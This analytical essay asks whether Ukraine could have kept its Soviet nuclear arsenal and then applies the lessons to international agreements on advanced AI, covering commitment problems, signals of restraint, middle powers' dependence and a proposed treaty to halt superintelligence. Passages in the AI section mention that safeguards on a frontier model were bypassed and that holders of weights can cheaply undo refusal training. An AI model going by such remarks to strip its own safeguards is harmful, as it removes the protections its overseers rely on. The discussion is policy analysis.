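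Rublee (2015), in *Fantasy counterfactual*, wrote that the idea of a nuclear-armed Ukraine "groans under the weight of its technical, political and strategic assumptions". Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Could Ukraine Have Retained Soviet Nuclear Weapons?* (2022) makes a similar case, adding that Ukraine lacked the facilities to take a warhead apart safely. This is too dismissive on the technical side, because Pakistan and North Korea started with less and succeeded. But Ukraine could not fire the weapons it had in 1994, so keeping them would not have given it a working arsenal right away. It had a good chance of building its own force over the next five to ten years.

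### What would it have cost?

Those years would have been expensive and dangerous. Nuclear power supplied about 30 per cent of Ukraine's energy and ran on Russian fuel, which Russia could have cut off. Ukraine's diplomats expected sanctions. According to Pifer, Ukraine would also have lost loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, its 1994 partnership agreement with the European Union, its partnerships with the United States and NATO, and most of the Western aid of the later 1990s.

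Bogden doubts that the West would have held out. He suggests it might have come to regard Ukraine as "too nuclear to fail" and paid to keep it stable. Pakistan is a precedent, since it built its weapons against American wishes and later received billions of dollars in American military aid. But that aid took many years to arrive, and Ukraine's economy was collapsing in 1994.

Russia might also have attacked, and it knew exactly where the missiles were. Budjeryn and Bunn report that several former officials and scholars at a 2019 conference thought trying to keep the weapons would have put Ukraine's independence at risk. Russia could have sabotaged the programme or used force. Mearsheimer thought a preventive attack unlikely because Ukraine had a large conventional army, fallout would have drifted over Russia, and Russian leaders could not have been certain that Ukraine would not fire a warhead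 back.

That argument is fair for a Ukraine that already controlled some of its weapons. It is much weaker for the first months, when Russian commanders would have known that Ukraine could not fire them. Russia's army was in poor shape, as its war in Chechnya showed from December 1994, but bombing fixed silos is far easier than capturing a city.

### Would it have deterred Russia?

Mearsheimer and Pifer disagree about whether Ukraine, had it survived the transition, could have retaliated effectively after a Russian first strike. Mearsheimer calculated that if a surprise attack destroyed every Ukrainian bomber and 90 per cent of the 176 missiles, 18 missiles with 128 warheads would survive. He thought that Russia would be devastated if only 13 of those warheads reached its cities. Pifer argues that a first strike would have left Ukraine with little to retaliate with, while Russia would always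 have had enough weapons left to devastate Ukraine.

They disagree more about how much damage is enough to deter an attack than about the numbers. Mearsheimer's standard, that a small chance of losing several cities is enough, seems reasonable for an attack that Russia could choose not to make. But his arithmetic needs correcting, because 50 of the 128 warheads were on SS-24s, which could not hit European Russia. The other 78 were on SS-19s and would still have been frightening, but only until those missiles wore out.

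Whether nuclear weapons would have deterred Russia also depends on the kind of attack. Russia took Crimea in 2014 with very little fighting. To stop it, a Ukrainian president would have had to threaten a nuclear strike on Moscow, and so risk one on Kyiv, over some occupied airports and public buildings. Putin might well not have believed the threat. Nuclear weapons have not stopped India and Pakistan from skirmishing, as Bogden acknowledges, and in August 2024 Ukraine itself sent troops into Russia's Kursk region without provoking a nuclear response.

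A working Ukrainian arsenal would probably have made the 2022 invasion too risky for Russia, but it might not have saved Crimea. A nuclear threat is most believable when a country's survival as an independent state is in danger, as Ukraine's was when Russian forces marched on Kyiv in 2022. The Intercept's *Lesson From Ukraine* points out that no nuclear-armed state has ever faced a full-scale invasion.

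### What Ukraine's leaders thought they were giving up

Few people in Kyiv weighed the decision in these terms. Sinovets and Budjeryn found only one prominent advocate of a deterrent, Volodymyr Tolubko, a member of parliament and former missile commander, and he wanted to run it jointly with Russia. When the foreign ministry listed the benefits of keeping the weapons in February 1993, it put deterrence last, after benefits such as membership of the "nuclear club" and a stronger position in negotiations. President Kravchuk seems to have thought mainly about what using such weapons would mean. He told a Dutch interviewer that even a conventional missile fired at a nuclear power station would be a catastrophe, and mentioned Chernobyl.

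Ukraine's foreign ministry claimed ownership of the weapons in writing in December 1992, telling embassies in Kyiv that Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia all had "undeniable rights" to become nuclear states. The Defence Horizon Journal's *Nuclear Weapons and Ukraine* disputes the ownership claim, arguing that Moscow had only stationed the forces in Ukraine and never ceded them.

Some politicians valued the weapons as a way to keep American attention. Ian Brzezinski, an American who advised the Rada, told visiting scientists in 1994 that Ukrainians believed the United States would step in to stop a Russian invasion as long as the weapons were there.

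The NPT made keeping a nuclear deterrent less attractive. More than 160 countries had joined by then, so keeping the weapons would have made Ukraine a pariah. Budjeryn and Bunn suggest that without the treaty, the same weapons might have looked like a mark of status. Thomas Graham, the American lawyer who had gone to Lisbon in 1992, went to Kyiv in September 1994 and presented the treaty as the "Club of Civilization". This argument suited a new country that wanted Europe to accept it, though Graham thought the Ukrainians had already made up their minds.

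Budjeryn does not think that disarming was a mistake. She thinks Ukraine got a fair deal, and in *Was Ukraine's Nuclear Disarmament a Blunder?* (2016) she called the popular account of it "a facile narrative that omits important facts". Her research is the best available account of why Ukraine disarmed, but it is weaker support for the view that Ukraine was right to do so. Ukraine's leaders rarely thought about deterrence and may have undervalued it. Some of the testimony comes from interviews conducted decades later with politicians who had reason to present themselves as responsible, and many files are still secret.

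### Did Washington press too hard?

Bogden's main complaint is that the Clinton administration never seriously considered anything but complete and rapid disarmament. Clinton called Kravchuk about disarmament on his sixth day in office, before his administration had reviewed its policy. A few months later, Kravchuk told him he feared Ukraine would break up, beginning with autonomy for regions such as Donetsk. Ukraine proposed keeping only its most advanced weapons, and the United States refused. Bogden says the administration also ignored a slower timetable.

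Partial disarmament would have left Ukraine with a poor deterrent, because its newest missiles, the SS-24s, could not reach European Russia. Keeping even those would have left Ukraine outside the NPT, with most of the drawbacks of being a nuclear power.

The case for delay is stronger. Yuriy Kostenko, the environment minister who led the Rada's working group on the treaties, argued at the time that Ukraine should keep the SS-24s until they wore out and use those years to find other protection. He published a critical history of the disarmament in 2015. Scientists who met Kravchuk's Defence Council in April 1992 argued that Ukraine should dismantle the warheads at home and turn the uranium into reactor fuel itself. Stanislav Konyukhov, a missile designer, added that Russia relied on Ukrainian engineers to maintain its SS-18s, so Ukraine could demand that Russia maintain Ukraine's warheads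 in return.

Kostenko told Budjeryn that nobody had seriously considered an independent arsenal. He thinks the mistake was accepting too little money and such weak security promises. In Polonska's *Statements on Ukraine's own nuclear weapons are just political talk, ex-minister says* (2024), he also says that Ukraine has no realistic basis for becoming a nuclear state again.

It is uncertain whether Ukraine would have gotten better terms by waiting. Pifer says the talks would have stalled if Ukraine had held out for a real guarantee, and that neither side foresaw what Russia would do. Soldatenko disputes the claim about foresight, pointing out that Ukraine repeatedly asked for protection while Russian politicians were claiming Crimea. Strobe Talbott, later Clinton's deputy secretary of state, said in 1992 that no country needed guarantees against Russia more than Ukraine did. The French president,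 François Mitterrand, warned his Ukrainian counterpart, "Don't believe them, they will cheat you."

The danger was visible, but the United States did not want to be obliged to respond to it. If Ukraine made a mistake in 1994, it was more likely in accepting the terms it did than in disarming. Even that is hard to establish, because nobody knows whether the United States would have offered more.

### Regret

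Ash Carter, who oversaw American dismantling aid in the 1990s and later became defence secretary, told the 2019 conference that he was not satisfied with how the agreement had turned out, but that the Ukrainians had "made the right choice". Rose Gottemoeller, who had worked on the disarmament at the White House, said it had given Ukraine two decades of peaceful development, but that Ukraine had not used the time to reform its defences. Both had helped carry out the policy and were speaking before the full-scale invasion.

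In April 2023, Bill Clinton told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that he felt terrible because he had persuaded Ukraine to give up its nuclear weapons, and Ukrainians believed Russia would not have invaded if they still had them. He accepted personal responsibility but did not explain how Ukraine could have kept a working arsenal.

Ukrainian opinion has changed greatly. In December 2024 the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology telephoned 2,000 adults and found 73 per cent in favour of restoring nuclear weapons and 20 per cent against, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Two-thirds of Ukrainians support restoring country's nuclear arsenal* (2024). Fewer were in favour when the pollsters said Ukraine would lose Western support. If it would also face sanctions, 46 per cent were in favour and 44 per cent against. If it had the resources to hold out until the weapons were ready, 58 per cent were in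 favour. Mathers (2025), in *Thirty years ago Ukraine got rid of its nuclear arsenal*, gives the 58 per cent without the condition about resources, which overstates how willing Ukrainians were to rearm without Western support.

In mid-1994 only 30 per cent had wanted to keep the weapons, while 50 per cent wanted a non-nuclear Ukraine. The two surveys differ because one asked about keeping existing weapons and the other about building new ones. Only 5 per cent named nuclear weapons among their main concerns in 1994, Rubryka reports.

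Support for having nuclear weapons had already risen to 49 per cent in 2014, after Russia took Crimea. In 2024 it was highest among people who trusted NATO, so many Ukrainians seem to want nuclear weapons as well as allies. The 2024 survey left out occupied areas and people who had fled abroad since the invasion. It is good evidence of how insecure Ukrainians feel, but not of whether Ukraine could realistically have kept the weapons in 1994.

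### Do states that disarm get punished?

Ukraine is now cited in a more general argument against giving up nuclear weapons. The Intercept says countries that trade a nuclear deterrent for promises are "often signing their own death warrants", and contrasts Ukraine, Libya and Iran with North Korea and Pakistan. Hoffman adds Iraq, which had dismantled its programme before the United States invaded in 2003. North Korea's government has drawn the same lesson, and in 2011 one of its officials called Libya's disarmament deal an invasion tactic.

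The pattern is less clear once South Africa and Kazakhstan are included.

| | What it gave up or kept | What followed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Gave up Soviet weapons it could not launch | Russia attacked in 2014 and 2022 | Russian claims on Ukraine that predate its disarmament |
| Kazakhstan | Gave up Soviet weapons it could not launch | No attack | Good relations with Russia |
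| South Africa | Dismantled six warheads of its own | No attack | Fading threats in the region |
| Libya | Gave up an unfinished programme in 2003 | NATO bombing helped rebels to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 | An armed uprising |
| North Korea | Kept its weapons | No invasion | Artillery within range of Seoul, and an alliance with China |

The Intercept mentions neither South Africa nor Kazakhstan. Picking cases because they ended badly will make disarmament look dangerous whether or not it is. The list should also include countries that considered nuclear weapons and decided against them. Carl Robichaud (2023), in the magazine Asterisk, names Sweden, Canada and Australia among the first to consider them, and nobody has invaded any of the three since. Trying to get the weapons can also be dangerous. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

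A complete list would not settle the question either. Only four countries have given up nuclear weapons that they had built or inherited, and three of them did so at the same time and handed the weapons to Russia. States in serious danger are also more likely to want nuclear weapons and to be attacked, so a simple comparison cannot separate the effect of the weapons from the effect of the danger. Nuclear weapons cannot explain why North Korea was not invaded in the more than fifty years between the end of the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006.

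Governments may act on the lesson anyway. Kim Jong Un declared North Korea's nuclear status irreversible in September 2022. In 2018, Budjeryn and Sinovets warned that, after what happened to Ukraine, future disarmament deals would have to offer more and include firmer security commitments.

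## What can the case show about giving up or limiting advanced AI?

Governments face a similar choice over advanced AI. Some researchers want every country to stop short of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Others expect only the United States and China to build the best systems, and everyone else to have to rely on them. Either way, a country would forgo a powerful capability and trust others not to take advantage.

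Writers on AI seldom mention the Budapest Memorandum. The clearest use of it is one reader's comment, left in 2026 under an online essay that compares the Baruch Plan with a pause in AI development. The plan was a failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The reader cited Ukraine and thought the world had learned that great powers' guarantees are worthless to a country without nuclear weapons. The reader's remedy was to build trust through costly signals, but the comment is mostly about nuclear weapons. Researchers who worry about broken promises over AI usually argue from game theory and don't mention Ukraine.

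### The commitment problem

The theory they use comes from the study of war. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which both sides know that one of them will later gain by breaking the settlement. In 2006 Robert Powell showed that a large, fast shift in power can cause a war in this way even if neither side is mistaken about the other's strength or aims.

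In an invented example, country A has a weapon and country B wants some of A's land. B would lose 30 by attacking, but would also gain 20 if A is still armed or 70 if A has disarmed. Attacking would therefore leave B 10 worse off while A is armed and 40 better off once A has disarmed. If B promises not to attack, it will keep that promise only if breaking it would bring a further loss of more than 40, for instance through sanctions. Even if B is sincere when it signs, it will still face that temptation later.

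Disarming can still be sensible for A. Suppose A would lose 70 if B attacked, and keeping the weapon would prevent an attack but cost A 30 in upkeep, sanctions and lost aid. Disarming is then better if the chance of an attack after disarming is below 30/70, or about 43 per cent. If A disarmed when the chance was lower than that and B attacked anyway, A's decision would still have been right.

Ukraine in 1994 was weaker than A because it could not fire its nuclear weapons, so it lost little immediate protection by disarming. The larger shift in power came afterwards, as Russia recovered from the collapse of the 1990s. If attacking had cost B 80 in the early years, B would have left even a disarmed A alone. Once the cost fell to 30, the same promise would have failed.

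The exchange of reactor fuel for warheads largely avoided this problem, because each side could stop if the other did. But Russia could not trade its promise not to invade in the same way, and by the time it broke that promise, Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold.

### Can a leader in AI reassure its rivals?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply Fearon's and Powell's work to AI. They imagine that the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on every rival and stay ahead. A rival that feared for its survival might attack first. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince such a rival that it didn't need to attack.

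They are not sure such an advantage is possible. Its holder would have to reduce the damage from retaliation to a tolerable level, which would require meeting demanding technical conditions. They cite Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) on this point, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection to which Fearon contributed. But even if the advantage is impossible, fear of it could start a war.

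In their model, the leading country is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival holds back, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to use it. An aggressive leader also wants to avoid the war, so it will imitate any signal whose burden it can bear. Patell and Guest examine four kinds of signal, which differ in when the leader bears that burden.

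| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Does it restrain an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | Only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI follow rules | No |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a foreign military base | No |
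| Reducible costs | Now, but it gets the money back by keeping its promise | Assets that a third party holds | Only if the deposit is at least as large as the gain |

Sunk and installment costs fail to show that the country leading in AI is restrained, because an aggressive country has even more reason to accept them than a restrained one. Peace gives it the chance to dominate later. A public pledge works somewhat better, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might be too weak to do so.

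Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising. The United States could, for example, keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But the deposit would have to be enormous, and the United States might be able to take the chips back by force.

Two problems make every signal harder to believe. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that a restrained government may become aggressive, because its leaders change or because power changes them. In the model, a rival stays peaceful only if the chance of such a change is no greater than its loss from a preventive war divided by its loss from being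 dominated. If it would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, a risk above 20 per cent would make it attack, even if it fully trusts the present government.

Patell and Guest don't discuss Russia, but both problems fit what happened to Ukraine. The memorandum was a public pledge, so it constrained Russia only as far as Russia feared the consequences of breaking it. Yeltsin signed it when Russia was weak and needed Western help, but Putin later led a stronger Russia and wanted different things. When he took Crimea, he evidently thought Russia could bear the sanctions and the damage to its reputation. Ukraine could not have predicted this by studying Yeltsin's intentions.

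A more ambitious idea is a foreclosure guarantee, which removes the option of domination. The United States might build AI that lacks the dangerous capabilities, or that refuses to use them even on its government's orders. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably. A rival would also have to check that the United States had no secret systems without these limits. Even a system with these limits might help invent weapons or design a successor that would obey such orders.

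Patell and Guest quote Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". They agree that reassurance would be very hard if a rival were certain that the United States would gain the advantage and want to use it, but they think real governments will be much less certain. Several modest measures together, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into AI systems' rules and giving Congress more say over first strikes, might then be enough to prevent an attack. These measures might only have to work until the rival caught up.

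Ukraine's experience supports those who doubt written promises. It is weaker evidence against Patell and Guest, who call private diplomatic assurances "cheap talk" and look for something stronger. Russia broke its promise after almost twenty years. A pledge about AI might only have to last a few, but a rival would be unwise to relax for that reason.

### Can countries without frontier AI trust promises of access?

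Most countries will never lead in AI and will have to decide how far to depend on those that do. According to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development*, a 2025 publication from Oxford, if these countries adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier can restrict the service, keep back its best models or take their data, but if they hold off, they may fall behind economically and militarily. Ukraine's choice was easier in this respect, since it did not need warheads to run its economy.

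*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower wins the AI race. For this to work, the superpower must build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid an extremely destructive war. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* points out that the ally must then hope the superpower still respects its sovereignty. That paper instead recommends a binding agreement among middle powers to prevent superintelligence. They could begin the agreement without the superpowers.

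A patron's promise is more believable than Russia's was, because a friendly country has less reason to break it. But a friendly country's intentions can also change after it makes the promise (the type shift problem). Such an alliance can lead to a position like that of Belarus, which now hosts Russian warheads it does not control.

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly access to AI can end. On 9 June the American company Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Three days later it received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was cutting off all users because it could not reliably check their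 nationality in real time.

The government was worried because Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same software flaws. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

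Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites the episode as evidence that the risk to middle powers is "not abstract". That is fair, but the directive is a poor parallel to Russia's attack on Ukraine. It did not break a promise of access, it cut off Americans as well, and it lasted less than three weeks. It shows that the United States can withdraw access within hours and without consulting its allies, but it does not show whether the United States would do so to coerce them.

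Dependence on a foreign AI provider is also harder to insure against than dependence on fuel. Lawfare notes that countries can stockpile oil or weapons, but a foreign provider can switch off a frontier model at will. Ukraine could keep the fuel rods Russia had already delivered.

In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, Davidson proposes that middle powers bargain while they still can. The United States needs their help, including their chips and chip-making equipment, to stay ahead of China. Middle powers should offer this help in return for access to the best AI, and be ready to sell to China if the United States refuses. They could also buy shares in AI companies and host the companies' data centres.

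The essay, published in Forethought's newsletter, recognises that the United States might go back on the deal once it had superintelligence. It suggests that allies demand kill switches on American data centres, which would let them destroy the centres if the United States withdrew access. This would raise the penalty for breaking the promise above 40. But the United States would have a strong reason to disable the switches in secret, and a false alarm could lead allies to destroy the data centres of a country that had kept its word. It is also hard to imagine Washington agreeing to this while it could still refuse.

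Davidson also wants superintelligence that refuses to help crush middle powers. He admits that making this refusal binding might require the United States to permanently hand military and political power to AI. Verifying that the refusal was binding would be more like predicting who would win a civil war than inspecting a machine.

Davidson's advice to bargain early fits what happened to Ukraine, which lost its bargaining power once it disarmed. Chip suppliers are in a stronger position because their customers keep needing new chips, though superintelligence might eventually help the United States make its own.

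Brookings warns against threatening to withhold these supplies, because that would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It recommends keeping enough capacity to change suppliers, with openly released models as a fallback. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) similarly argues that Europe needs "AI latency" more than AI sovereignty. In nuclear strategy, a latent power is a country that could build a bomb fairly quickly but has not done so. Such a fallback would not match the best American systems, but it would make a cut-off less damaging and so less tempting as a threat.

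Kazakhstan is again trying to stay on good terms with rival powers. According to Brookings, it has signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, and joined China's new AI cooperation organisation. Belonging to both may get harder. Reuters reported in August that the State Department had drafted a letter telling Pax Silica's members that they cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations.

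### Can a halt last?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has drafted a treaty to stop its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train AI and restrict dangerous research. Because the members do not trust one another, they would verify the caps by tracking AI chips. People could keep using today's safe applications.

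The draft also provides for enforcement, which the Budapest Memorandum did not. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Article I forbids members to build superintelligence or let anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. Article XII covers sanctions and, if other methods fail, recognises a right to carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

Having the right to attack would still not oblige members to do so. If China or the United States cheated, the other members would have to decide whether to strike a nuclear-armed country, and fear of war with Russia kept Western troops out of Ukraine. But if MIRI is right about the danger, the members would have a stronger motive than Western countries had in Ukraine, because they would be defending themselves as well as the treaty.

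Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that countries would restrain themselves in exchange for restraint by others, because armed forces want many of the capabilities that a halt would forbid and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They prefer deterrence, with each power threatening to sabotage a rival's project if it came close to dominance. Their objection is strong against a voluntary pause but weaker against MIRI's draft treaty, which includes both inspection and the threat of force. It still raises the question of why rivals would sign such a treaty.

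A halt to advanced AI development could be useful even if it eventually failed. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and did not test a nuclear weapon until 2006. The treaty was not the only thing that slowed it down, but 21 years is a long time in AI. MIRI wants to delay superintelligence until people can develop it safely, and a temporary halt might give them enough time to learn how.

### Where warheads and AI differ

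Ukraine disarmed next to a country that kept thousands of nuclear weapons. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, the United States and China would stop developing more advanced AI together, so neither would be left defenceless unless the other cheated. The Baruch Plan is a closer precedent for such a treaty. The Soviet Union rejected that plan, which would have required it to give up its chance of building a bomb while the United States kept its own bombs until controls were in place. Ukraine's case is more relevant to middle powers, which might forgo frontier AI while a superpower keeps it, although most of them would be giving up a chance to build it rather than something they already had.

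Verification was also easier with warheads, which Ukraine could count, ship and watch Russia dismantle. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy, so inspectors who see one copy deleted can't tell whether others remain. Patell and Guest add that someone who has the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. This is why MIRI's treaty concentrates on chips, which are physical objects. But chips also have ordinary uses. And because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power, inspectors would have to lower the caps over time.

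The know-how would also remain after a halt. This makes a halt less reliable, but also less risky for a country that honors it. Ukraine would have needed years to rebuild a nuclear arsenal. A country that paused its AI work but kept its chips and researchers could resume much sooner if a rival cheated, though it might still be too late if a lead of a few months were decisive.

The greatest difference from the nuclear case is that superintelligence may endanger whoever builds it. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If governments believed this, they would have a reason to keep their promises even without the threat of punishment.

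The earlier example can be adapted to show how much depends on that belief. Suppose B would gain 70 by secretly building superintelligence, at a cost of 30, but would instead lose 200 if it lost control of the system. Cheating is then worthwhile only if B puts the chance of losing control below about 15 per cent. A government that believed the risk was 30 per cent would stop of its own accord, and one that believed it was 5 per cent would carry on. Russia's leaders did not have to fear that the warheads they received from Ukraine would turn against them. For AI, whether governments keep a promise to stop may depend less on its wording than on whether they agree about the danger.
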